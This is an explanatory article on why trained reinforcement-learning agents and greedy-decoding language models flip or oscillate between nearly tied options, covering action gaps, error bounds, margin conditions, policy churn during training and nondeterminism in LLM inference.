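# Near-equal options in learned policies: why trained agents flip, oscillate and fail to choose

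## What happens when a trained agent rates two options almost equally?

Buridan's ass is a donkey that stands midway between two equal piles of hay, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. It is named after John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan* the donkey appears nowhere in his writings. Buridan held that the will can put off a decision when the goodness of an option is uncertain. Later critics thought it absurd that freedom could consist in doing nothing, and the donkey probably began as their parody of him. A much older version of the idea appears in Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, which mentions a man equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, who is "bound to stay where he is". Aristotle uses the man as an analogy for a theory he rejects, that the earth rests at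 the centre because it has no more reason to move one way than another.

When a trained agent rates two options almost equally, it still acts, because its code returns an action at every step, even in a tie. But a tiny error in its ratings can change which action ranks highest. If another error reverses the ranking at the next step, the agent moves back to where it started, and it may go back and forth indefinitely.

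### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (the program that acts) by letting it try things and scoring the results. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is its current situation, including its position, its remaining charge and which patches of floor are still dirty. An action is a move it can make, such as driving forward or turning left. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, say 1 for a newly cleaned patch and 0 for anything else.

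The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, a dirty patch three steps away is worth an eighth as much as the same patch here, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth 97% as much. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) calls an agent with γ near zero myopic and one with γ near one far-sighted.

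A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. "If the bumper touches something, turn right" is a policy. In the agents discussed here, a neural network implements the policy. Many of these networks compute a value Q(s,a), which is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. For the vacuum cleaner beside a dusty rug, "forward" might score 5.2 and "turn left" 5.0.

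Greedy choice, or argmax, takes the action with the highest score, so the cleaner drives forward. Deep Q-Network (DQN), one of the two training methods that de Priester and colleagues examine, produces agents that choose this way. If two actions have exactly equal top scores, typical software returns the one that comes first in its list, so the donkey would eat instead of starving.

Softmax choice draws an action at random, with higher-scored actions more probable. The probability of action a is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/T), where the temperature T controls how much the scores affect the choice. At T = 1 the cleaner drives forward about 55% of the time, and at T = 0.1 about 88%. Some methods choose actions without using value estimates. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the other method in the same paper, the network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws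 its action from that distribution.

A memoryless policy acts on the current observation alone, like a robot cleaner that turns away from any wall it meets and keeps no map of the rooms it has finished. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) restates the classical result that, when the agent observes the full state, some memoryless policy without any randomness does as well as any other policy. When the observation hides part of the state, memory can help a great deal. Randomness can also help a memoryless policy in that case, though *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on how general the benefit of randomness is.

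Whether a policy counts as memoryless depends partly on what the state includes. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) explains that a policy with a finite memory can be modeled as a memoryless policy by adding the memory to the state. For example, if the cleaner has a display that shows its last move and the network reads that display, a memoryless policy can depend on that move.

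### A corridor with a reward at each end

A simple example is a corridor whose two ends are 21 steps apart. At each step the agent moves one square left or right, and reaching either end gives a reward of 1 and finishes the run. The discount factor is 0.99. The agent observes its current square and has no memory of how it got there.

The two ends are an odd number of steps apart, 21, so there are two middle squares instead of one. Square a is 10 steps from the left end and 11 from the right. Square b, immediately to its right, is 11 steps from the left end and 10 from the right.

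For an agent on a, discounting every step by 0.99 makes the left end worth 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and the right end worth 0.99^11, or about 0.895. (Textbooks usually leave the first step undiscounted, which would divide every value here by 0.99 and change no choice.) The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, and at a it is about 0.009. A greedy agent with exact values steps left from a and right from b, so it always reaches an end by the shortest path. A softmax agent with the same values and a temperature of 0.01 would step left from a only 71% of the time.

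So a memoryless policy can solve the corridor. Any failure there must come from errors or noise in the scores, or from randomness in the choice.

### Four things that "indecision" can mean

People use "indecision" to mean picking arbitrarily, choosing differently in the same situation, going back and forth, or deciding too late. Some of these do far more harm than others.

The arbitrary pick is harmless. A shopper facing identical soup cans can take any of them without being irrational. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this "picking". In a passage that Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they reserve "choosing" for cases where differences in a person's preferences determine what the person takes. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing are equally desirable, each in the right circumstances. If the corridor were 20 steps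 long, an agent on its middle square would be in the shopper's position, with both ends 10 steps away. Taking the first action in the list would do no harm, provided the agent then kept going.

A flip is a change in the agent's preferred action. In the simplest case, the agent evaluates the same state twice and prefers a different action the second time, because a sensor reading varied slightly or more training changed the network in between. One flip at square a sends the agent right instead of left. If it then continues to the right end, it takes 11 steps instead of 10 and loses about 1% of the value. That loss is hardly worth fixing for its own sake, but flips make an agent harder to predict, and repeated flips can cause the more serious problem of oscillation.

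Some changes of action are not flips. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give three reasons why a person's choices may vary: the person may be indifferent between the options, may be indecisive between them, or may be trying something other than the best option to see how it goes. Experimentation has a direct counterpart in agents that take random actions during training to explore. Indecisiveness, in the sense of having no judgment about which option is better, has no obvious counterpart in an agent that scores every action with a number, because any two numbers can be compared. When such an agent appears indecisive, either its scores have changed or it has moved to a state with different scores.

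Oscillation is repeated flipping over time, in which each move undoes the previous one. Suppose errors make the agent's network rate right higher on a and left higher on b. The agent then steps back and forth between a and b. Each round trip multiplies what it can still collect by 0.99², about 0.98. After 35 round trips half the value is gone, and if the errors never change, the agent collects nothing, even though the error at each square was worth only 1%.

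A related problem appears in decision theory. *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that someone who systematically randomizes between options they cannot compare may make a series of decisions that loses money, and that deliberately selecting one of the options avoids the loss. For example, a collector who cannot rank a painting against a watch might toss a coin over every swap offered. The collector could trade the painting for the watch, and then the watch for a slightly worse painting, even though each swap looked acceptable at the time. The corridor agent, by contrast, can compare its options, though inaccurately. But it also judges each step without regard to earlier ones, and it can also lose through a series of moves that each look fine.

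Oscillation also occurs in models of animals. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish by the motion of visual attention* (2024) describes a simulated fish that moves back and forth between two or three others as it follows them swimming side by side. An observer who saw only the fish's track would have trouble identifying its goal. It is similarly hard to interpret a maze-solving network that goes back and forth, because it might have the wrong goal or lack a skill.

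An agent can also decide too late. Suppose the corridor's rewards vanish after step 30. An agent that starts on a can make ten round trips to b and still reach the left end in time, but if it makes an eleventh, it misses the reward. Each choice is quick, because an ordinary feedforward network does the same amount of computation whether its scores are close or far apart, but the delay builds up over many choices. A single choice can also take too long. This is the subject of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's principle that a discrete decision based on a continuous range of inputs cannot be made within a bounded time.

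Oscillation and lateness are the two that do real damage. Flips matter mainly because they can lead to either one.

### A tie between targets and a tie between steps

Two equally attractive targets often cause no trouble, because an agent outputs steps rather than targets, and a step can be clearly right while the choice of target is still open.

An agent stands at the foot of a T-shaped hallway, five steps from the junction, with a reward at the end of each arm. The arms are also five steps long, so both rewards are 10 steps away and tied. Forward is still the better next step, worth 0.904, while going back first is worth 0.886 because the agent would have to retrace its path. The agent could change its preferred target on every square of the stem without walking an extra step. Although the targets are tied all the way up the stem, the agent faces a tie between next steps only at the junction,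 where left and right are worth the same.

Insects appear to behave in much this way in open space. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, put fruit flies and desert locusts in a virtual white landscape with two identical black pillars. Most of the animals first headed between the pillars, then turned to one, apparently at random, when the angle between the two reached about 110 degrees for flies and 90 degrees for locusts. Around 30% went straight to a pillar. The researchers considered whether the animals were switching their gaze between the pillars as they approached, but found no evidence of this in the animals' headings.

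Putting off the choice loses little progress at first, while the angle θ between the two targets is small. If the targets are equally distant, a short step midway between them brings the animal closer to both by cos(θ/2) of the step's length. That is 98% at 20 degrees, 71% at 90 degrees and 57% at 110 degrees. In the corridor the ends are 180 degrees apart, so the figure is zero. No step there brings the agent closer to both ends, which makes the corridor hard for its size.

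The reverse also happens: steps can be nearly tied where targets are not. The corridor shows this too.

| Agent's position | Worth of left end | Worth of right end | Value of stepping left | Value of stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step from the left end | 0.990 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| 5 steps from the left end | 0.951 | 0.851 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Square a | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.895 |
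| Square b | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.904 |

One step from the left end, the values of the two targets are far apart, 0.990 against 0.818, but the values of the two steps are much closer, 0.990 against 0.970. This is because each step is valued as if the agent acts well afterwards. An agent that steps the wrong way would then turn round, which adds two steps and, at γ = 0.99, lowers the value by only about 2%. The two comparisons are the same only on a and b.

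An agent can rate two steps equally even when it has only one goal. De Priester and colleagues trained a simulated vehicle to steer round an obstacle to a goal. With a little sensor noise, the vehicle could get caught between two equally good routes, left and right.

Some ties between steps do no harm, however often the agent flips. On an open grid with a single reward up and to the right, "up" and "right" can have exactly the same value, and an agent that alternates between them still reaches the reward by a shortest path, because neither step undoes the other. On squares a and b, however, the error at each square favours a step that undoes the one favoured at the other.

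## How small an error is enough to change the chosen action?

On square a of the corridor, an error of about half a percent in each of two estimates is enough to change the chosen action. Stepping left is worth 0.9044 there and stepping right 0.8953. If the network's estimate is 0.005 too low for left and 0.005 too high for right, the estimates are 0.8994 and 0.9003, and a greedy agent steps right.

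### The gap and twice the error

The action gap on square a is 0.0090. Suppose no estimate in a state is off by more than ε. Then:

- the estimate for the best action is at least its true value minus ε;
- the estimate for any other action is at most its true value plus ε.

The action gap is the difference between the true values of the best and second-best actions. If each estimated value is within ε of the true value, the best action keeps an estimated lead of at least the gap minus 2ε, so the greedy choice can change only where the gap is at most 2ε. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) proves this for two actions, as a step towards bounding how much reward an agent loses. Kolomeytsev's *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) proves it for any finite number of actions.

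A gap below 2ε between two scores makes a flip possible, but the errors also have to close the gap between them. If the network overrates both steps on square a by 0.3, the ranking stays the same. This helps explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off, which Farahmand set out to account for.

### Why the gap is small everywhere in the corridor

The gap between the two actions' values is 0.0090 on the two middle squares, 0.018 one square nearer an end and 0.020 right beside an end. It is this small because a wrong step usually adds only two steps to the agent's route. An agent d steps from the nearer end can collect γ^d, or γ^(d+2) after one wrong step, so the gap is γ^d × (1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, 1 − γ² is only 0.0199. On the middle squares a wrong step adds just one step, so the gap is about half as large.

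The gaps are so similar in size that a modest increase in error lets many more squares flip. If no estimate is off by more than 0.004, no square can flip. With errors of up to 0.005, the two middle squares can flip, and with errors of up to 0.01, all 20 can.

The gap in value between two actions depends on the discount factor. Stepping the wrong way and turning back reduces the value by 19% at γ = 0.9, 2% at 0.99 and 0.2% at 0.999, so the options are closer in value for a more far-sighted agent. Gaps are large where a step is irreversible. If square b were a pit with no way out and no reward, stepping right from a would be worth nothing, the gap would be 0.904, and errors of up to 0.45 would not change the agent's choice.

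The gap can also understate the loss from choosing the wrong action, because Q(s,a) assumes that the agent takes action a once and acts optimally afterwards. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating gives an immediate reward but has a one-in-two chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently, and abstaining is slightly better. If the gap is 0.01, an agent that eats one slice and then stops loses 0.01. But an agent whose estimates wrongly favour cake will eat again each time it returns to the same state. Its expected loss is 0.01/(1 − γ/2), or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99, which is twice the gap. The paper also proposes training rules that widen the gap.

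### How often noise flips the choice

The 2ε condition covers the worst case. For a typical case, suppose each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or 0.0141, and the choice flips when that difference favors the worse action by more than the gap. This happens 26% of the time on the middle squares, 10% of the time one square nearer an end, and 8% of the time beside an end.

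A network usually computes all its scores from the same internal features, so their errors may well rise and fall together rather than being independent. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, the chosen action in the middle squares flips only 2% of the time. If the errors were always equal and opposite, it would flip 33% of the time.

A softmax agent can take the lower-scored step even when its scores contain no error. How often it does so depends on how large the temperature is relative to the gap between the scores. At the middle gap, the agent takes the better step about 71% of the time at the temperature of 0.01 used earlier, about 52% at 0.1, and 99.99% at 0.001.

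A softmax draw gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the highest total. The standard deviation of these numbers is about 1.28 times the temperature. A temperature of 0.01 therefore adds slightly more noise than in the Gaussian example, and the agent picks the worse step slightly more often, 29% of the time instead of 26%. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) describes a training method that uses this randomness deliberately. The method starts with a high temperature, while the estimates are poor, and lowers it as they improve.

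### What can move an estimate

The 26% means different things depending on where the error comes from.

After training stops, a network normally returns the same scores for the same input, so its error on square a stays the same. If 100 separately trained networks had errors of the size assumed above, about 26 would prefer right on square a, and each of those would prefer it on every visit.

With sensor noise, the input varies even when the agent is in the same place. A single network would step right on about 26% of its visits to a, with no way to predict which ones.

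Moving one square from a to b reverses the ranking even when every value is exact, so an agent that drifts or is nudged can change its preference.

Each training update changes the network's weights, which changes the scores in many states at once. Kolomeytsev combines this drift with the error in the scores. His algorithm predicts where each action leads and uses a network to estimate the value of the resulting state. If the network's values have moved by at most δ since the last saved copy, and the scoring adds an error of at most η, the total disturbance is Λ = γδ + η, and the choice can change only where the gap is at most 2Λ. In the corridor, a drift of 0.003 and a scoring error of 0.002 would together be enough to flip the choice in the middle squares, though neither would alone.

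Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding errors are far too small to matter in the corridor. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, the gap is 0.0039. Rounding the final scores cannot reverse the ranking of two actions, but it can make their scores equal, and then the choice depends on their order in the list. Rounding in the middle of the network's calculation can reverse the ranking.

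### A single flip costs only the gap

If the agent takes the second-best action once and acts optimally afterwards, it loses value equal to the gap, by definition, so one flip on square a reduces the value by only about 1%.

Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) explain in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that an agent is likely to confuse two actions whose values are close, but loses little by doing so. A larger gap makes the mistake more harmful but less likely. Farahmand's slides for the 2011 paper illustrate this with pictures of food. Some choices are easy even without knowing exactly how good each dish is, and in others picking the wrong one is "not a big deal".

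Fox and colleagues draw the consequence that noise does most harm in between, where the gap and the noise are about the same size. They argue this in words, and the Gaussian example puts numbers on it. The expected loss from one choice is the gap times the probability of a flip:

| Gap | Chance of a flip | Expected loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 0.0005 |
| 0.009 (middle squares) | 26% | 0.0024 |
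| 0.018 (one square nearer an end) | 10% | 0.0018 |
| 0.020 (beside an end) | 8% | 0.0016 |
| 0.050 | 0.02% | 0.00001 |

The loss peaks at a gap of about 0.0106, slightly more than the standard deviation of each error. With noise of this size, the middle of the corridor is close to the worst case. With a tenth of the noise, the middle squares would almost never flip.

Fox and colleagues point out that an error at one state can spread to others during training. Q-learning, the method they set out to improve, updates an action's score using the highest estimated score in the next state. Choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates. When two actions there have the same true value and each estimate has an independent error of standard deviation 0.01, the higher estimate is on average 0.0056 too high. The update then passes this inflated value back to the previous state. If a whole region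 of states has inflated values, an action that leads there can look best even though its true value is much lower than another action's. A large gap in true value therefore does not always protect the agent while it is still learning.

### Counting the near-ties

How much an agent loses overall depends on how many of the states it visits are near-ties. Farahmand's 2011 paper limits their number with an assumption borrowed from statistics, where it is called a margin condition. For some constants c and ζ, and for every t above zero,

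P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c × t^ζ.

The probability is over the states that the best policy visits in the long run. A larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. Exact ties are not counted, because neither choice is wrong there.

If no estimate is off by more than ε, the agent can choose wrongly only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. Such states make up at most a share c(2ε)^ζ of the total, and each wrong choice loses at most 2ε, so the loss is at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ). This bound shrinks faster than the error whenever ζ is above zero. At ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Farahmand also ran a simulation on a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95. After k rounds of computation, the error had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^k and the loss to 0.95^(1.85k), so each halving of the error cut the loss to about 28% of its previous value.

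The full bound has one more factor, which grows with how heavily a policy can concentrate its visits on a few states. This weakens the guarantee for an agent that keeps returning to squares a and b. Even if near-ties are rare across the corridor, such an agent would spend all its time on them.

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the condition to any finite number of actions and give a rule of thumb that the exponent ζ is generally 1 when states vary continuously, like positions on a floor. The gap falls to zero along the boundary between "go left" and "go right" and grows steadily on either side, so the width of the strip of near-ties is roughly proportional to the error. They prove this when values are linear in the features that describe a state, and argue informally that it holds more widely.

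The exponent is infinite when the number of states is finite, because there is then a smallest non-zero gap. In the corridor the smallest gap is 0.0090, so the agent makes no mistakes once every error is below half of that, 0.0045.

These exponents determine how fast an agent improves with data. Earlier analyses suggested that the loss shrinks like 1/√n with n recorded transitions, so 100 times more data would cut it to a tenth. An exponent of 1 gives 1/n, so the same increase would cut it to a hundredth. Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with two actions, using between 64 and 512 transitions and 70 repetitions at each size. The loss shrank like n^(−0.96), close to the 1/n rate.

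Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. Kolomeytsev applies the margin condition to the gaps in the network's current values, because the agent acts on these values during training. A disturbance of size Λ then causes an error that grows at most like Λ^(1+α/p), where α corresponds to ζ and p reflects how heavily the error measure weights large mistakes. He also constructs a one-step example that attains this rate, so no proof could improve the exponent.

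Small errors in a network turn exact ties into near-ties. In a corridor 20 steps long, for example, the two directions are equally good on the middle square, but the network will score them slightly differently. Kolomeytsev therefore gives the share of exactly tied states its own term in the bound.

The other paper, *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026), deals with continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Angles arbitrarily close to the best one are almost as good, so there is no second-best angle and no gap to measure. The paper instead considers how steeply the value falls as the action moves away from the best one, and assumes that states where it falls slowly are rare. Under its definition, these states include those where two very different actions are almost equally good, such as steering left or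 right around a tree, even if the value falls steeply around each.

The result also depends on how smoothly the estimation error varies between actions. If neighbouring angles have nearly the same error, the error hardly changes how they rank. When the value falls at least quadratically away from the best angle in every state, and the error changes at most in proportion to the change in angle, the loss again shrinks like 1/n.

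### Deciding more often makes ties closer

An action that lasts a hundredth of a second changes less than one that lasts a full second, so the values of different actions move closer together when an agent reacts faster. This can work against the improvement one would expect from faster reactions.

Dividing each step in the corridor into ten makes flips more likely. Five of the original steps from the left end, the gap falls from 0.019 to 0.0019, because a wrong move takes the agent only a tenth as far off course. With the same Gaussian errors as before, the chance of a flip rises from 9% to 45%. Each flip does a tenth as much harm, but the agent makes ten times as many decisions and gets nearly half of them wrong. If the errors are redrawn at every decision, the agent's average progress at that point drops from 82% of full speed to 11%.

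Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove the general result. An agent that holds an action for a short time δt collects a reward proportional to δt and moves a distance proportional to δt. If the value changes smoothly with position, then

Q(s,a) = V(s) + a term proportional to δt,

where V(s) is the value of the state itself. Everything that depends on the action is in the last term. As δt goes to zero, all actions get the same value and the scores no longer indicate which is better. At any realistic δt some difference remains, but if the network's error is much larger than that difference, the ranking is likely to be wrong.

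The proof requires a smooth value function. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that may or may not have enough momentum to swing to the top. On the boundary between the two cases, even a very short push makes a lasting difference, so the gap between action values does not vanish.

They also trained agents at several decision rates on five standard control tasks, using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a value-based method for continuous actions. As the time between decisions shrank, performance fell for a simulated four-legged walker (Ant) and a two-legged runner (Half-Cheetah), and became more erratic for a pendulum. They did not test PPO.

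Their remedy is to have the network learn (Q − V)/δt, which stays at a usable size however short the time step δt is. This made training much less sensitive to the time step on three of the tasks. But enlarging a difference also enlarges the noise in it. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) shows this for environments with random movement, using agents that predict the whole distribution of possible returns for each action as well as the average. As δt shrinks, differences between the averages shrink in proportion to δt, while differences between the full distributions can shrink as slowly as √δt. Making decisions 100 times as often therefore cuts the differences between averages to a hundredth, but may cut the differences between distributions only to a tenth. Dividing by δt restores the averages but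 makes the spread around them grow without limit as the time step shrinks.

Wiltzer and colleagues compared the two scalings in simulated option trading, averaging over ten stocks and ten training runs. Dividing by √h gave the best results at all but the two lowest decision rates, even though the differences between averages still shrink under that scaling. At 35 decisions per second, a standard distributional method without rescaling had trouble distinguishing two opening actions, one of which ended the episode immediately with a return of zero.

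*Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which algorithms designed for separate time steps became unstable at high decision rates. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) points out that if a bound on regret (the reward lost while learning) grows with the number of decisions, it grows without limit as the time step shrinks, even when the agent runs for the same length of time. The paper looks for conditions under which value-based learning stays fast at any decision rate.

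## How often are trained networks that close to a tie?

Near-ties are common. In agents that learn to play Atari video games, a single training update changes the top-scored action in about 10% of states. In small language models that always pick the highest-scored word, the two best scores are within 0.001 of each other at about 1% of steps, which is frequent enough for a tiny rounding difference to change an answer partway through.

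### Measuring policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a network's choices change from one training update to the next. For each state, they calculated how much probability moved between actions:

W = ½ × Σ |π(a) − π′(a)|,

where π(a) is the probability of action a before the update, π′(a) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions. If an update changes left and right from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, W is 0.1. A greedy policy gives all its probability to one action, so W is 1 if the top action changes and 0 if it stays the same. Averaged over many states, W is then the share of states in which the choice flipped.

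DQN training already keeps an older copy of the network to help compute its training targets. This copy is updated to match the current network every few thousand updates. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks' top actions when they were exactly one update apart, using states from the agent's stored experience.

Across 15 Atari games, Double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less, changed its top action in about 9% of states per update. R2D2, an agent that has a memory and learns from much larger batches of experience, did so in about 6%. A DQN agent is updated about ten million times in training, so at 10% per update, its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

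Schaul and colleagues measured how many updates it takes for the top action to change in 10% of states, and found that it takes about one. When they asked more than 50 researchers in the field, including three of DQN's inventors, to guess the number, the median answer was 1,000 and the guesses ranged from 1 to 1,000,000.

Other kinds of learning involve far fewer changes. On small grid problems, methods that calculate exact values in a table change the preferred action about once per state during training. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its label for an average image about ten times.

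Much of the churn is unrelated to improvement. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play had stopped improving and was arguably perfect, each update still changed about 5% of its choices. But the churn eventually faded in a version of the agent that took no random actions.

By the 2ε condition, a churn of 10% means that at least 10% of the sampled states were near-ties relative to a single update. The true share is probably higher, because many near-ties will not flip on any given update. With R2D2, the share of states with a different top action rose quickly with more updates, then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. It was little higher after 100 updates than after 20. If every state were equally likely to flip, the share would keep rising towards 94%, the chance that two random choices among R2D2's 18 actions differ. The plateau suggests that one large group of states keeps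 flipping while the rest stay settled.

### What makes the choices change

Some Atari actions do the same thing. In Pong, only moving up, moving down and staying still matter, but R2D2 chooses among all 18 controller inputs. Schaul and colleagues tested whether the agent was just swapping one input for an equivalent one, which would make churn trivial. They checked which actions replaced which and found no sign of this. They also gave the agent three identical copies of every action, and the switches still did not concentrate among the copies.

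Advantage Learning, one of the gap-widening training rules that Bellemare and colleagues proposed, lowers the scores of all but the best action. Under this rule, action gaps grew and churn fell substantially. Within each training method, larger gaps also tended to go with less churn.

An agent's data shift as it learns, because its choices determine which states it sees. To test whether this causes churn, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN on 50 million frames of play, then froze a copy and used it to generate all further experience while the original network kept learning. Churn stayed high. The network's training targets normally shift too, because they depend on its own changing estimates. Churn remained high even when the researchers replaced these targets with the rewards that the frozen copy went on to collect.

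Churn dropped sharply when the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that the rest of training only fit a linear function. The more layers they left trainable, the more churn they saw. They argue that churn requires both a deep network and noisy updates. An update based on only 32 recorded transitions shifts the scores in every state, even those that have little to do with the transitions.

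A toy game called Catch shows where the flips happen. A ball falls down a small screen, and the agent moves a paddle sideways to catch it. The game is small enough that the true value of every action can be calculated. Well after the agent had mastered the game, the flips were concentrated in states where the action gap was zero. While the ball is high, for example, the agent often has time to move either way and still catch it. The agent's choice flipped less and less often in states where a wrong move would lose the ball. This helps explain how the Pong agent could keep changing its choices without playing worse.

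In preliminary tests in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, churn was higher, at about 20%. Schaul and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent can easily undo most actions there at the next step. Most actions in the corridor are also easy to undo.

### Whether churn helps or harms learning

To explore, Double DQN took a random action 1% of the time for most of training in these experiments. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions after the first 2% of training, it still did well in many games. They also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by letting it act with the older copy of its network, which stays the same for 7,500 updates at a time. This sometimes lowered its scores. When they removed both the random actions and this churn, performance collapsed in most games. They conclude that churn is itself a form of exploration.

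They argue that churn may even lead to better exploration than random actions. The next greedy step often undoes a random one, whereas a changed network can push the agent the same way for several steps. Churn also probably favours actions the network already rates as nearly best, which helps in games where a bad move is fatal.

The agent needs much less churn than DQN produces, though. Refreshing the network that chooses actions only about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. Churn is also not always enough, since R2D2 did worse without random actions in about half the games.

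Tang and Berseth (2024) focus on the harm in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*. Each update changes the network's values in states outside the training batch. Those values then affect which actions look best and what the network learns at the next update, so errors can compound. PPO has a related problem. It limits how far an update can move an action's probability, but only for states in the current batch, so probabilities in other states can move further.

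Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of states. For value estimates, the penalty is the average of

(Q_now(s,a) − Q_before(s,a))²,

where "before" means one update earlier. CHAIN reduced churn, and it improved the scores of Double DQN on simplified Atari games and of PPO on most of the simulated control tasks they tried. It also helped with larger networks. When they made PPO's networks four times wider than usual, CHAIN raised the average score over six runs from 3,014 to 4,917 for the four-legged Ant, and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a simulated humanoid. Tang and Berseth point out that the penalty also helps a network keep its ability to learn, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from steadier choices.

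These results are compatible with the claim that churn helps exploration, since a fraction of the usual churn is enough to help. In Schaul and colleagues' own tests without random actions, Advantage Learning had less churn than the standard method and scored higher. But low churn does not guarantee a good score. On the game Freeway, the two of their three runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much less churn than the run that succeeded.

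*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) links churn in value estimates to a failure of PPO in a grid of four rooms. PPO learned to avoid the bottom room, although the best route goes through it. A modified version evaluated each policy for longer before moving on to the next. It overestimated values less and found the best route.

Two networks can also disagree because they come from separate training runs. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the softmax temperature to reduce this disagreement. They prove that if the two networks' scores differ by at most Δ in some state, and both agents use a temperature of Δ/κ there, then the agents' probabilities for any action differ by at most a factor of e^(2κ).

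In the corridor, if two networks' scores differ by at most 0.005, a temperature of 0.05 gives κ = 0.1 and keeps their probabilities within a factor of 1.22 of each other. But they agree partly because both choose almost at random at that temperature. Even an agent with exact values steps left from square a only 55% of the time.

Hussing and colleagues therefore raise the temperature only where they expect runs to disagree. Each agent trains two value networks, and they use the difference between the two as a proxy for the difference between separate runs. Across 18 control tasks, this cut the divergence between runs by up to a factor of about 100 and roughly halved the variation in total reward. The agents performed about as well by the end of training, but needed somewhat more experience to get there.

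### Once training stops

Churn compares successive versions of a network, so it is zero once training stops. With fixed weights, a greedy agent changes its choice in a given state only if its input or its arithmetic changes. A churn of 10% during training means that many states are close enough to a tie for a modest disturbance to change the agent's choice. But sensor noise or rounding may disturb the scores much less than a training update does, so the finished agent may flip in fewer than 10% of states.

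Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the weights and the input the same and vary only the arithmetic.

### The same prompt, different texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. In greedy decoding, or "temperature 0", the software always takes the token with the highest score. The scores reflect how likely each token is, rather than how much reward will follow, but near-ties affect the choice in the same way.

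In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test of this on Qwen3-235B. The company gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and let it write 1,000 tokens each time, which produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so most of the differences arose later.

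The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding them one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is less than half the spacing and the total rounds back down.

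Yuan and colleagues write that the order of additions can vary with how a GPU's parallel threads happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that this matters here. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same result every time. But the result for a single row changed when the lab processed that row alone instead of with others.

A server does something similar when it groups several users' requests into a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the GPU code splits up its sums differently for different sizes, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this account too, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware instead of repeating identical runs.

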